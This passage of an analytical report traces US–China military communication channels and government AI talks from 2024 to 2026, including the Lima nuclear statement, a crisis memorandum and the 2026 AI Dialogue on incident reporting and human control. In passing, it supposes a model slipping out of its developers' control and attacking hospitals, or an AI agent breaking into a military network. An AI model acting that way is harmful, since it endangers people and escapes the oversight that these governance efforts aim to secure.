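In his Singapore speech, Dong said that China was willing to work with all parties to strengthen security governance in "emerging" areas, according to CRI's *Chinese defense minister addresses Shangri-La Dialogue on China's approach to global security* (2024). Chinese officials often include AI among these areas, but Dong was making a general offer to the region, not commenting on talks with Washington. The Chinese statements about Geneva came from the Foreign Ministry, which also kept the meeting quiet. The Independent reported that the meeting did not come up at that ministry's daily briefing.

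### How the AI talks and the military channels were connected

Both governments traced the Geneva talks to the Woodside summit, and a Chinese-language report by Global Times traced the military channels there as well. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) treated military contact, AI and the fight against fentanyl as three deals from that summit. This shared origin is weak evidence that the two militaries took part in the AI talks, because the counternarcotics talks also came out of Woodside and nobody takes this as evidence that the militaries took part in them.

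No official publicly identified with the military meetings of 2024 also appears as a participant in the Geneva talks. The nearest connection on the American side is the National Security Council staff, where Chhabra worked under Jake Sullivan, who met General Zhang Youxia that August. On the Chinese side it is the Foreign Ministry, since the 1998 maritime agreement provides for diplomats on each delegation. Officials within each body could have shared information about the two sets of talks. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command reposted the White House notice about Geneva, but this does not show that the command was involved.

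The published accounts of the 2024 military meetings do not list AI as a subject. Wu listed the topics of the April call between Austin and Dong as bilateral and military relations, Taiwan, the South China Sea and international "hotspot issues". The two men met in Singapore seventeen days after the Geneva talks. The American account, *Austin Emphasizes Open Lines of Communication Between U.S., China Militaries* (Vergun, 2024), stressed communication and Taiwan, while *Bottom line stressed at Sino-US defense talks* (Jiang, 2024) led with Dong's call for no conflict and no confrontation. Liang and Kuramitsu wrote that US officials confirmed to reporters that nuclear weapons concerns were on the agenda in Singapore. Human control of nuclear weapons would have fitted under that item, but no public account records that it was discussed.

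The same goes for the last maritime safety talks of the year, held in Qingdao from 6 to 8 November. According to the Ministry, officers reviewed how the two sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and discussed the agenda for 2025. The Ministry's review of the year, *The MND Summarizes China's Military Diplomacy in 2024* (2025), says the two militaries gradually restored "strategic communication" and regular dialogue, but its line on the United States does not mention AI.

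The AI talks and the military channels probably ran separately. These summaries are selective, and the Ministry's statement on the theater commander call named no specific subject, so officers may have discussed drones or targeting software without either government reporting it. But both presidents had endorsed the subject, so it would be odd for neither government to want credit for discussing it.

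### Should officers take part?

Chinese scholars had made a case for this separation before Geneva. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, argued that the two governments could agree more easily on AI in society than on military AI, given how little they trusted each other. Xiao and Zhu thought official talks on military AI were unlikely in a US election year and wanted experts to discuss it in unofficial meetings, known as Track II dialogues.

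Xiao and Zhu's center at Tsinghua University had worked with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese ambassador, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general (Xiao and Zhu call him an admiral), started the project. It invited official observers and sent reports to both governments. The experts worked through scenarios such as the use of large AI models in battlefield decisions. They also agreed on the meaning of 25 terms, but still differed over how to tell "autonomy" from "intelligence".

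People with military experience also took part in unofficial talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined a US–China meeting on AI in Thailand in May 2024. He said in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (Vincent, 2024) that such meetings allow candid discussion that governments might not be able to have.

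The history of the military channels offers another argument for keeping AI talks separate from them. AI talks that depended on officers might stop whenever Washington approved an arms sale to Taiwan. Beijing's August 2022 cutoff weakens this argument because it included civilian talks too.

Those who wanted the talks to cover military AI started with nuclear weapons. Manoj Harjani's RSIS commentary, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), proposed human control of nuclear weapons as a joint priority and pointed to the growth of China's arsenal, from an estimated 410 warheads in 2023 to 500 in 2024. *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) quoted Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, calling such control "a low bar to clear". China-US Focus suggested that later rounds might include the defense departments,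 but doubted that a hotline for AI incidents would work any better than earlier US–China crisis lines.

The Geneva talks may not have needed military officers, since diplomats can negotiate a sentence about human control. But diplomats are less able to explain how a PLA warning system uses AI, or what an American commander would do if a drone's software failed near a Chinese ship. Those questions require people who operate the equipment, and the maritime safety talks already bring them together. A modest first step would have been to add unmanned aircraft and vessels to the agenda of those talks.

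### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi discussed nuclear weapons again when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", a phrase close to one Wu had used a year earlier. Sullivan called it "an important statement about the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

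This was a change in China's public position. On 10 September, the same day in China as the theater commander call, about 60 countries at a conference on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding text that included human control of nuclear weapons. China did not join them. The headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) overstates the text, which did not ban anything. But the White House had also disclosed that China would not commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*.

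It is not clear who negotiated the Lima sentence. Sullivan presented it to reporters, which suggests that his staff handled it for the Americans, but there is no similar evidence of who handled it for the Chinese. The PLA would surely have had a view on a statement about nuclear command, but it is unknown whether the PLA helped draft the sentence or merely approved it.

Twelve days later, a reporter asked Wu about military relations in light of the Lima meeting. According to the Ministry's *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense on November 28* (2024), he replied that the two militaries had kept up some dialogue and should work toward "non-conflict and non-confrontation". He did not mention the nuclear statement, but neither did the reporter, so his answer is poor evidence of reluctance. Later in the press conference, he praised the "unmanned intelligent equipment" at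 the Zhuhai air show, including an uncrewed combat vessel and a squad of robotic "wolves".

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment the United States made in 2022 with Britain and France is broader, covering "all actions critical to informing and executing" that decision, and the Seoul text likewise refers to "all actions" concerning the weapons' use. Under the Lima sentence, an AI system could still sort the warning data that a president sees in a crisis, or recommend a response, while a human formally remained in control. The leaders did not define that control or provide any means of checking it, and for conventional weapons they offered only the general appeal to prudence.

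## Military contacts, the new AI dialogue and the Ministry's statements in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. His administration kept the military channels, which the Pentagon and the PLA still ran, and revived the AI talks from May 2026. The US Treasury and China's trade negotiators took over the AI talks from diplomats. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

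### Hegseth's claim of new channels

After meeting Defense Minister Dong Jun in Kuala Lumpur, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025 that the two had agreed to set up military channels. Most of the channels they could have set up already existed. Every channel promised at Woodside was back in use by September 2024, and the two militaries had created their crisis communication working group in 2020. The main change was that Dong was willing to meet his US counterpart, after refusing to meet Austin in Laos a year earlier. Trump and Xi had just met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, which probably made it easier for Dong to see Hegseth.

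The Pentagon made a similar claim in July 2026. Robson of Stars and Stripes quoted Alvaro Smith, who holds the post Michael Chase held under Biden, as saying that military communication was "stronger than it has been in years" and that Hegseth was "repairing a once broken" channel. The first claim is plausible, but "broken" describes the channel in 2022 and 2023 much better than in January 2025. Smith was speaking at the Chinese embassy, at an event for the PLA's 99th anniversary, so some warmth was to be expected. Ambassador Xie Feng also welcomed the improvement there, but listed four "red lines" for Washington: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development.

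A few days earlier, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, had received Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister. American defense officials were thus still looking for Chinese counterparts outside the Ministry of National Defense.

Paul Buchanan, a security analyst in New Zealand, told Robson that Trump's trade measures had made the thaw possible. In his view, Washington showed resolve by accepting economic losses and could then offer better military ties as an "olive branch". That may help explain the friendlier tone of 2026, but not why the channels exist, because Biden and Xi restored them without a comparable trade fight.

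### The crisis communication working group and its memorandum

The crisis communication working group has met only four times in six years. Its first meeting was apparently the video conference on managing risk in October 2020. The second took place in 2024, after the freeze. The third must have fallen between that meeting and the fourth, which was held in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026.

On 13 November, the Ministry confirmed the fourth meeting when a reporter asked about a Pentagon readout. Its spokesman, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, said the two sides had discussed how to carry out the presidents' consensus, strengthen communication and "avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation". He did not say who had led the delegations.

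The group had a new task by then. The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported on 20 September that the two sides were discussing better communication channels. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. After its eight numbered items, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". They also agreed to keep searching for the remains of missing American servicemembers in China.

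The memorandum was probably still unsigned in early December. The November meeting was the obvious place to negotiate it, since the working group covers the same subject, but Chen did not mention it ten days after the meeting. It is also absent from Xinhua's summary of the Ministry's press conference on 26 November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be a natural occasion for a signing.

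Neither government has published a draft, so it is unclear what the memorandum would require. The most useful provision would be a duty to answer calls, since China refused the Pentagon's call about the balloon in 2023. A text that only describes how to place a call would not address such refusals.

### The maritime safety talks and a milder Ministry

The two militaries also held maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), which relied on the Ministry's account, reports that these combined the year's second working group meeting with the annual meeting under the 1998 agreement. The officers reviewed how both sides had followed the Rules of Behavior for encounters at sea and in the air, discussed ways to improve safety, and settled the agenda for the 2027 working group meeting. Trump and Xi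 met in Shenzhen on the second day, but the two sides had held maritime talks regularly since 2024, so the timing may mean little.

The reporter who asked Chen about the working group on 13 November also cited reports that Hegseth and the head of US Indo-Pacific Command might soon visit China. Chen neither confirmed nor denied the reports and said only that the two defense establishments were coordinating on dialogues at different levels, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). He had been just as vague in October, when he answered a question about the next military contacts by saying that the PLA was ready to strengthen communication and "properly manage differences".

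Chen's answer of 13 November contains no complaint about the United States, unlike the Ministry's statement on the January 2024 policy talks. Chen also said that one purpose of the talks was to avoid miscalculation, which was the reason the United States had given for the theater commander call.

The Ministry adopted the presidents' new official vocabulary, which is no better defined than the old. In 2023 it called "equality and respect" the basic premise of military ties. According to Xinhua's *Chinese military to work with U.S. side to strengthen cooperation, manage differences* (2026), Chen spoke in October of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", the same wording as in the September outcomes.

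Chen's answers on 26 November show how far the change went. In 2024 Dong had protested to Austin about an American missile system in the Philippines. By the time Chen spoke, the US Air Force had begun deploying its newest F-15EX fighters to Kadena, on the Japanese island of Okinawa, its first overseas base for the aircraft. According to the Chinese Ministry of National Defense, Chen instead accused Japan's government of "remilitarization" and urged Washington to be vigilant and help defend the results of the Second World War. The September outcomes had also included a reminder that China and the United States were allies in that war.

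As in 2024, better talks with Washington did not bring any visible restraint in Chinese operations around Taiwan. At the same press conference, a reporter asked about more than 100 Chinese navy and coast guard ships in the western Pacific, which analysts at an American think tank saw as a demonstration that the PLA could cut Taiwan off. Chen called the training entirely legitimate and accused others of hyping it.

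### The AI talks move to the trade negotiators

Trump and Xi agreed to new government talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported two months later that the governments had announced few details. Concern about AI had risen in both countries after the American company Anthropic released its Mythos model in April, which showed an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that the talks would let Washington see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials have a good reason to reveal little if that is the American motive.

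The first session took place in the United States over the weekend of 19 September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of trade with the United States, led the Chinese delegation to the round. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent used the meetings to press for a channel for reporting AI incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Ministry of Commerce, not its foreign or defense ministry, then described the session as the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism. The Geneva talks had taken place two years earlier, so the session was the first only under that mechanism.

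During the state visit that week, the presidents agreed to make the talks permanent and to create the incident channel. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI. It also said the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese list of outcomes calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both accounts say the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI and next meet in November.

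They left open what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations said that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to take up specifics in November, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It proposed three subjects:

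- a shared scale of AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control over a model;
- rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines, the information to share and consequences for failing to report;
- a wider framework that would bring in more countries.

Bessent's plans only partly overlapped with this list. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese commentary called for penalties for countries that did not report incidents, but Bessent did not mention penalties.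 Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying on 10 November that "we have begun that important work", but he could have meant the September session. He also said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Five days after that summit, the Chinese news site Caixin ran a column by Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, whose caption still described the next round as set for November. Searches found no report of a separate round by early December, and no list of participants. Officials may have made the November round part of the preparations for Shenzhen, as they had made the September session part of the trade talks, or they may have missed the date.

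There is no evidence that either defense ministry took part in the 2026 AI Dialogue. Its known leaders are economic officials, and the publicly proposed topics concern AI companies and their models. China's list of September outcomes also presents the dialogue separately from the military memorandum, much as the Woodside readouts separated AI from the military channels. There is less evidence about who took part than there is for Geneva, where both governments at least named the institutions that attended.

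The separation could cause trouble, because the September summit produced plans for two warning systems. If a drone's software failed near an American ship, the military channels would be the obvious place to report it. If a company lost control of a model that then attacked Chinese hospitals, the AI incident channel would fit. But a break-in by an AI agent on a military network could be reported through either, and the PLA might take it for a deliberate attack while civilian officials were still deciding whom to tell. Neither government has explained how the two systems would connect.

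### What Trump and Xi agreed about military AI

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and called this one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The readout does not mention military AI.

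The wording has varied a good deal since 2023:

| Statement | What humans must control | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| The Ministry, November 2023 | Weapon systems | China's alone |
| Lima, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Both governments |
| Bessent, November 2026 | Military decisions, or the launch of major operations | The United States' alone |
| Xinhua, November 2026 | AI in general | China's alone |

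In the same interview, Bessent first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second statement is much weaker. A general who approved an offensive and then left AI to choose every target would satisfy it but not the first. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because a person can be involved by pressing a button without understanding what the system has recommended.

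If Bessent's account is right, China privately accepted a principle that goes well beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons covered at Lima. The principle would still commit the PLA to little, because few systems meet Beijing's narrow definition of an autonomous weapon. Most armed drones would be allowed, as would the uncrewed combat vessel that the Ministry's spokesman praised in 2024, provided an officer sent it out. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

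The American position is not much stricter. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and that American companies had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers. Xi still discussed AI safety with Trump, although his government had protested in Geneva against chip controls. In this respect, the AI talks seem more resilient than the channel between defense chiefs did in 2024.

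The two governments could also discuss the subject that week at a United Nations conference on limits and bans for autonomous weapons, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, according to AFP's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). Neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's reported remarks connect the Shenzhen understanding with that conference. China's 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI repeats the phrase "prudent and responsible". Prudence is an even looser standard than human control, because each military can judge for itself whether it has been prudent.

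### The Ministry's part

The Ministry had no visible role in the Shenzhen understanding. Defense Minister Dong was visiting Italy and Britain from 15 to 21 November, according to the transcript of the Ministry's November press conference, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026). He was therefore in Europe when Xi and Trump discussed AI. The Central Military Commission could have advised Xi without him.

The Ministry did speak about military AI during the year. It responded to questions on 11 March about reported Pentagon demands for unrestricted use of companies' AI, on 30 July about an AI arms race, and on 24 September about American use of AI in military operations. All three questions concerned AI as a matter of military rivalry. Also on 24 September, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that the first session of a new AI dialogue with the United States had taken place.

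Xinhua's summary of the press conference on 26 November, a week after Shenzhen, includes no question or answer on AI. The summary is selective, so a reporter may have raised the subject. If so, Chen should have been able to answer, because the press conference took place at the Commission's Office for International Military Cooperation, which conducts the PLA's policy talks with the Pentagon.
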